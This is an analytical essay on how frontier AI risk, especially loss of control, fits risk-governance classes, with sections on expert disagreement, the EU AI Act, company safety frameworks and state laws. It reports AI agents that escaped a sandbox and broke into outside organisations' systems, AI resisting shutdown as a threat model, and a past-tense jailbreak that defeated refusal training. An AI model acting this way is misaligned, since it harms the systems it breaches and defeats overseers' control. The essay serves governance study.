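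In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems couldn't combine such abilities well enough to cause loss of control. They also found too little evidence to tell whether the abilities would grow into a real danger. They describe a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, which is close to Renn's definition of an uncertain risk. They don't judge whether the risk is tolerable and recommend no particular policy, though they say managing it could require substantial preparation.

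| Camp | Causal claim | Stated confidence | Implied class | Tolerability verdict | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pessimists (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Present methods would give a superintelligence goals that lead it to kill everyone | Almost 100% for Yudkowsky | Close to simple | Intolerable | Treaty to halt development |
| Firm optimists (LeCun) | Bad design causes accidents, and gradual progress lets engineers fix it | 0% | Simple, at most complex | Acceptable; agents tolerable with standards | Safety standards, no slowdown |
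| Institutional view (Narayanan, Kapoor, Bommasani) | People and organisations limit how fast AI changes society | No probabilities | Between complex and uncertain | Tolerable with preparation | Resilience, reform and better evidence |
| International assessment (Bengio and colleagues) | Ability, tendency and opportunity would have to coincide | No single figure; experts disagree widely | Uncertain | None | No recommendation; early preparation may be necessary |

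### Who would call it ambiguous

Firm optimists and firm pessimists about frontier AI resemble the toxicologists who all considered the drinking water question settled and would have called the risk simple, even though they reached opposite verdicts. One might therefore expect both groups to call the risk from frontier AI "simple", and the people between them to call it "uncertain" or "ambiguous".

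The texts support this sorting only in part. "Simple" roughly fits both the optimists and the pessimists, though Yudkowsky and Soares have no accident record to draw on, and the aircraft to which LeCun compares AI may belong among the complex risks. "Uncertain" fits the international assessment well. But none of these writers treats loss of control as ambiguous in the IRGC's sense. Bengio and colleagues call its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous", but Renn would call gaps in such knowledge uncertainty. An official who mistook the phrase for a governance class would organise public forums, although Bengio and colleagues blame the ambiguity on poor evaluations and missing threat models.

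People who are unsure whether a catastrophe will happen can still hold firm views about policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano as both estimating the probability of catastrophe at about 50 per cent. Someone with that estimate is as unsure as possible about the outcome, but could easily find that risk intolerable.

A board that called loss of control ambiguous would be taking a position that both firm camps reject. Renn's definition of ambiguity requires accepted assessment results, which Yudkowsky and LeCun don't share. WRR's broader definition fits, but the label would also start a wide public debate. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that companies could build the fatal system while the debate went on. LeCun, who complains that talk of extinction terrifies the public, would object that the government was organising more such talk.

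The uncertain class isn't neutral either, because it leads to small, reversible steps. LeCun would consider these needless, while Yudkowsky and Soares would consider them useless if one of the steps kills everyone. The board can still rule out "simple" because qualified people disagree, although both camps would probably have chosen it.

Part of the problem is ambiguous even in the narrow sense. Bengio and colleagues note that some people may want to reduce human control over AI, or to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that 57 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that some present or future AIs may have a welfare that people should care about, while 21 per cent disagreed. Perfect knowledge of an AI's behaviour would not settle how much control over it is right, or how large a chance of catastrophe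 people should accept in exchange for cures and wealth.

Writing about AI regulation in general, Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties whose probability and impact nobody can calculate, so the word "risk" implies that we know more than we do. She also argues that defining a risk involves deciding whose interests matter, and that marginalised groups tend to lose out. The first argument supports the uncertain class and the second supports public deliberation, so a board that accepted both would have to run two procedures at once.

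### How far discussion moved the estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk could persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 participants read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online for eight weeks. The concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, usually political and economic ones.

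The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. These estimates almost match those of the pessimist and the sceptic in the invented solvent example. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

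This suggests that more expert work wouldn't help much, which favours "uncertain" over "complex". The evidence is limited because the organisers chose the 22 people for their disagreement. The groups also agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 30 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, but the thousand-year question also included milder outcomes than the question about the nearer future.

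The FRI sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent has very different implications from LeCun's 0 per cent. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a 0.12 per cent probability means almost ten million expected deaths. By the same kind of break-even calculation as for the solvent, a precaution that reliably prevented the catastrophe would be worthwhile for the concerned group if the loss was more than 4 times what the precaution would cost when there was no danger. For the sceptics, the loss would have to be more than about 830 times that cost, a condition many precautions against extinction would meet. At LeCun's 0 per cent, no precaution is worth anything. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether the probability is zero or small, which a forecasting record can hardly show.

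Such small numbers are also unreliable. People have no standard method for calculating p(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and they define doom differently. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, reports that question wording substantially affected the answers. It also cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. If a board relied on one survey question, the result might reflect the question's wording rather than respondents' views of the risk.

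FRI has since started a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions the same experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. In an ordinary survey, the average may shift only because different people answered. A panel could also help with classification, since estimates that converge as evidence comes in would favour "complex" and estimates that stay apart for years would favour "uncertain".

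### What the experts had read

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About 66 per cent of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew various technical ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

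Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation. These views resemble the causal claims of LeCun and Yudkowsky, which suggests that the firm camps hold extreme versions of widespread views.

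Many respondents didn't fit into either camp. Field reports that 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstated such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently hold both views if they found Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe absurd but also thought LeCun was careless to put the risk at zero.

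The least concerned respondents also knew least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Field takes the link between knowledge and concern as a sign that better communication could help, but it could also mean that people who already worry about AI read more about it. The FRI participants spent weeks on the arguments without converging, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

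The comparison between professions is weaker still. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.3 to the statement that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 2.9 for academics. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so it seems that only seven answered. Most came from a single fellowship programme. Field also warns that survey results can go out of date within a few years because AI changes so fast. In his survey, 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about, but fewer might agree today.

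### Four hazards instead of one

People who argue about "AI risk" often have different hazards in mind. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) separate these hazards in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Contributors to the report ranged from Huawei and Tencent to European safety groups. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems already do considerable harm, while effects on jobs and education build up slowly. The conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood".

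They recommend different responses for different kinds of harm. Authorities should contain frequent, fast-spreading harms promptly and monitor the slow ones. For harms that would be hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, set limits in advance and keep the option to shut the system down. This is close to what Renn recommends for uncertain risks, but it applies to one part of the problem instead of the whole.

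**Cyber misuse.** The evidence that criminals use AI does not depend on a theory of superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that competition organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer disclosed that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. The overall effect is harder to measure, because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection, and defenders can use the same tools to repair software.

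This is a complex risk because its causes are known but its effects are hard to quantify. LeCun might call it simple, since he blames recent incidents on poor security. Yudkowsky and Soares have no particular reason to reject either label, because their argument is about much more capable systems. The camps' classes are therefore adjacent, and their disagreement needn't stop a regulator from requiring better security.

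**Biological misuse.** The camps also largely agree that the harm would come from a malicious person using AI to make up for a lack of expertise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a recent model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. It remains unclear how much such advice helps someone who must still obtain materials and do the work by hand. Researchers could compare novices with and without AI, but such studies are difficult, and testing some dangerous abilities may require dangerous activities. As with recombinant DNA, caution can hinder the research that would settle the risk's governance class.

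That puts biological misuse between complex and uncertain. Several developers treated it as uncertain in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. LeCun is more confident, and said in Seoul that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, which would make the risk fairly simple. But Bengio and colleagues cite research in which merely putting a harmful request in the past tense could get around such adjustments. This dispute is at least narrow and technical, and more testing can help resolve it.

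**Labour disruption.** Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect tasks in about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment. Other studies found that the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations has fallen since late 2022, while the number of older workers has held steady or grown. Economists can study such effects as they appear, so labour disruption is a complex risk in the short term.

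Job loss is also the hazard that best fits the IRGC's meaning of "ambiguous". Even if economists agreed on how many translators would lose their jobs, people could still disagree about whether cheaper translation was worth it and who should compensate the translators. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure the disruption and reform the institutions that deal with it. The dispute about superintelligence matters only in the long term, because forecasts of mass unemployment usually assume that AI will do nearly every task more cheaply than people.

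| Hazard | Mostly agreed | Mainly disputed | Implied classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Attackers already use AI | How much harm it adds, and whether defenders gain more | Simple or complex |
| Biological misuse | Models can give expert-level laboratory advice | How far the advice helps a novice | Complex or uncertain; simple for LeCun |
| Labour disruption | AI can do or assist with many tasks | How fast jobs change, and who should bear the cost | Complex, partly ambiguous |
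| Loss of control | It would be disastrous if people couldn't regain control | Whether it is possible, and how likely | Simple at both ends, uncertain in between |

People who choose the same class want opposite policies only in the last row. A board that split the register entry could begin work on cyber misuse and employment without waiting for Yudkowsky and LeCun to agree. It would also avoid treating all of AI as a possible extinction threat, or none of it. Yudkowsky and Soares might object that the split makes human extinction one of four items, but the board can give an item more money and urgency without changing its class.

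However, the hazards partly overlap. An AI that is good at hacking would also be better at resisting attempts to shut it down. This overlap also makes the Hugging Face incident hard to classify. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no reported case in which AI had carried out a real cyberattack from start to finish. Five months later, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. No criminal was directing them, so "misuse" doesn't describe the incident well.

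LeCun sees a security failure that competent engineers could have prevented. Someone more worried about loss of control would ask why the agents went through the gap in the sandbox at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems on which scientists lack a consensus from problems that persist because organisations haven't put agreed methods into practice. Building a secure sandbox is mostly a problem of practice, and the board could file it with ordinary cybersecurity. Scientists have no agreed method for making an agent reliably stay inside a leaky sandbox, so that problem belongs in the entry on loss of control.

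## How frontier AI is being classified without agreement

LeCun and Yudkowsky still disagree about what frontier AI could do, but governments and AI companies are already classifying it. They sort models by ability or companies by size, rather than using Renn's four classes, and attach duties to the categories, so the categories work much like governance classes.

### The EU's "systemic risk" category

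The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a category for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists extra duties for the provider of a model in this category, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

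Under Article 51 of the Act, as amended up to July 2026, a model belongs in the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This test doesn't require estimating the chance of a catastrophe. LeCun and Yudkowsky could count the operations and get the same number, so the count serves as a proxy, like the persistence of a chemical in Renn's scheme. The category is closest to his uncertain class, because it leads to monitoring and safeguards while the size of the risk is unknown.

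*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Providers reserve computing power well in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before they finish training. The sorting can therefore come before the assessment, as Renn wanted.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". A company that shared LeCun's view couldn't get an exemption by arguing that AI in general is controllable, because the argument has to be about its particular model. The Commission also rejects safeguards as a ground for exemption, since a provider that has reduced a risk still has to keep managing it. In practice, the provider's best argument is that its model is less capable than one would expect from the computation used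 to train it, which it can support with test results.

The provider must make this case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it. If the Commission intends to refuse, it first gives the provider a draft decision and access to the file. If it accepts, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. This default resembles the EU's rule for modified micro-organisms.

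The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under *Recital 111*, it should base this decision on an overall assessment of criteria such as the quality and size of the training data. The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the Commission misjudged the original evidence would have to challenge the designation in the EU's General Court. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have challenged a systemic-risk classification there.

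### The scientific panel

The Commission can act on an alert from a scientific panel, which it appointed on 1 June 2026. The panel has up to 60 members, at least 80 per cent of them from the EU and associated countries, and can issue an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, the panel needs only a "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then choose whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk.

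A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, although the Commission's AI Office may refuse. A worried minority can therefore seek evidence even when it lacks the majority needed for an alert. This is a sensible way to treat dissent, because investigating a false alarm does much less harm than acting on one.

The panel is the nearest thing in AI regulation to a board that advises an expert agency. Unlike Renn's screening board, it has no seats for companies or campaign groups, which sit on a separate advisory forum. Its independence rules would also exclude LeCun, who left Meta to start an AI company. According to the European Commission, Bengio is a member and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI. The rule against financial interests is reasonable, but it may make the panel more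 worried than the field as a whole, because many optimists work for AI companies.

People outside the industry have no formal way to demand that the Commission classify a model. They can try to persuade the panel, but Article 52 gives rights of reply only to providers. If the Commission wrongly fails to classify a model, its provider has no reason to complain, and nobody else has the right to a review.

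The category also lacks a review date. The Commission must amend the thresholds "when necessary", which leaves it to decide when that is. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation in an internal document. NIH's first guidelines on recombinant DNA had the same weakness. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public institutions review their AI controls every three or six months and decide in advance which events would lead them to tighten those controls. The EU could adopt such a timetable without changing the category.

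The Commission has strong powers to look for evidence. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand access to models and to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission's evaluators to request a model's weights and any access that the provider's own employees have. Providers can object if they think an outside evaluator isn't independent. If the Commission uses these powers, it won't have to rely on what a company chooses to report.

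### Companies that classify their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI classify their models under policies they wrote themselves. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 linked capability thresholds to required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

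In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action". It had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for every earlier model, but it couldn't clearly do so for Opus 4 and wanted to study the model further. It did rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and for ASL-4, the next level up, for Opus 4.

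The policy's default rule required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In its report on the decision, Anthropic also said it wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary and expected to improve them through use. Starting early is useful when mistakes are easy to reverse. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, the company can relax them later, after spending some money and perhaps frustrating some biologists.

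OpenAI has made similar decisions under its Preparedness Framework, in which "High" is a level of capability that requires extra safeguards. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Under the framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and can ask for more research, but the company's leaders make the decision.

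Both companies chose the stricter class when in doubt, without waiting for a settled answer. But each company decides for itself what counts as doubt and can rewrite the rules. About a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard didn't have to protect against.

Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It explained that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but testing wasn't advanced enough to show whether they had crossed them. It had added safeguards in those cases, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting the rest of the industry to act. The new version relies more on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic has to argue its case and which outsiders review in some circumstances.

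This suggests that a default rule is easier to keep when it requires little sacrifice. Anthropic could add safeguards to Opus 4 and still sell it. Pausing because of the same inconclusive tests would have put the company behind competitors who read the evidence differently. A company acting alone is therefore likely to abandon a strict default in the cases where it would matter most.

The nonprofit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

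A provisional class depends on several of the areas where the frameworks are weakest. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing, but left unclear who would decide. Some had weakened their commitments without explaining why, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they were responding to evidence or to competition.

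The scores are only a rough guide. They measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and some of the evaluators had helped write the standard they applied. Anthropic's framework has also changed since then. But an outsider who wants to challenge a company's classification has little to work with except those commitments, so vague wording is a serious weakness even if the company behaves well.

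*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter default for deciding which risks to assess. Developers should leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they should record their reasons. A company whose founders agreed with LeCun would still have to examine loss of control, because other experts take it seriously, but it could conclude that the danger was small.

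### Laws that sort companies by size

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires only frontier developers above that revenue threshold to publish a framework.

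An accountant can apply this revenue test without an opinion about superintelligence, which leaves almost nothing to dispute about how a company is classified. A large developer is covered even if it argues that its models are harmless, and the state doesn't have to prove that they are dangerous. The cost falls on companies that can afford it, and the classification stays up to date because companies calculate their revenue every year.

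However, a company's revenue may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. In 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build superintelligence, at $32 billion although it had no product to sell. A developer that gives away a powerful model could also stay below the threshold, and even good evidence that the model was dangerous wouldn't move the developer into the higher category. From 2027, California officials must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, which could help with whole groups of companies but would be slow for a single dangerous model.

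These laws also leave it to companies to judge the hazard, and the companies describe in their frameworks how they will assess catastrophic risks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less or by writing vaguely.

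In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI clearly fell into the class of developers that SB 53 covers, but whether the model needed the safeguards depended on a framework that OpenAI had written and could revise.

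### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio.

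Under the default the statement proposes, governments would treat the development of superintelligence as intolerable while experts disagree, and those who wanted to build it would have to persuade everyone else. People can support this without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might still think that companies shouldn't take that chance on everyone's behalf.

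The two conditions for lifting the ban also separate facts from values. Scientists would judge whether people could control a superintelligence, and the public would judge whether it wanted one. This resembles running the procedures for uncertain and ambiguous risks at the same time. The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with the statement. In it, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The gap is large, though the poll comes from a campaigning organisation and the wording may have influenced the result.

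The statement leaves out most of what officials would need to apply it as a rule, including which scientists count, how many must agree, and who announces that they have. Yudkowsky would probably reject any plan that used present methods, so the ban could last indefinitely if firm dissenters had a veto. If they didn't, somebody would have to decide how much agreement is enough, preferably before knowing whom that would exclude. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus even on how to manage the risks of present frontier AI, so the statement's first condition is unlikely to be met soon.

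Governments would also have to decide which projects to ban. Nobody can be sure before training a model whether it will be superintelligent. LeCun might say that no current project comes close, while Yudkowsky might want to stop most of them. The original circularity problem would return, because officials would need to know what a system could do before deciding whether anyone may build it. A proxy such as the EU's compute threshold would let them decide without that knowledge, though it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

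Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that such a vague statement couldn't be turned into policy. Critics also ask how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one. Supporters often answer that drug companies must show a drug is safe before they sell it. But drug companies do this by first giving the drug to a few volunteers, and pessimists think there is no equivalent small trial for a superintelligence.

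Researchers could still learn from weaker systems during a ban, much as biologists continued with safer experiments after Asilomar. But the camps disagree about whether those lessons would apply to stronger systems, so an optimist could think scientists had met the first condition while a pessimist thought they had learned almost nothing relevant. A ban that also stopped the most informative experiments would make this disagreement harder to resolve.

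Vagueness is a weaker objection to a short public appeal than to a law. A government adopting the idea could name a body to assess the evidence, set a date for its first review, and replace "safely" with a numerical limit on risk. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the level of acceptable risk through a democratic process, and they cite the American aviation rule that allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A similar limit for AI would give developers a definite standard to prove they meet. But aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from tested parts and millions of flights, while nobody has an accepted method for estimating the chance that a superintelligence would escape control.

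The more serious objection is that a long ban could lead to many preventable deaths if superintelligence would cure most diseases and is very unlikely to cause a disaster. A worldwide ban would also need intrusive enforcement. These objections depend on the same disputed probabilities as the case for the ban. The statement's supporters would rather risk banning a safe technology than allowing a dangerous one, and any default rule requires choosing between those risks.

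### A test in July 2026

The existing and proposed arrangements meet the conditions for a workable provisional class unevenly.

| Arrangement | Review | What would change the class | Who looks for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk category | No fixed date; providers can request reassessment of a designation after six months | Evidence about a model's capabilities or impact | Providers, the Commission and its scientific panel |
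| Developers' frameworks | Set by each company | Capability thresholds, often loosely worded | Mostly the company |
| New York and California laws | Follows yearly revenue | Revenue, whatever the hazard | Nobody, for the purpose of sorting |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | None | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents should have led to a review of any provisional class for loss of control. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. According to the assessment, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control but refused to treat the uncertainty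 as evidence that people would stay in control, which fits the description of an uncertain risk.

The EU's response showed that a model still being tested could be dangerous enough for the EU's category before the category's duties clearly apply. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, but a company becomes a provider by putting a model on the market. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

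The other arrangements were less useful. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and its clause about models that deceive their developers has an exception for some evaluations, so it isn't clear that the breach qualified. Stelling and colleagues had already found that developers' measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped and were often just plans for research. The proposed ban wouldn't have applied, because the agents were not superintelligent.

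The UN panel can report that the evidence has changed, but no government or company is obliged to reclassify anything as a result.
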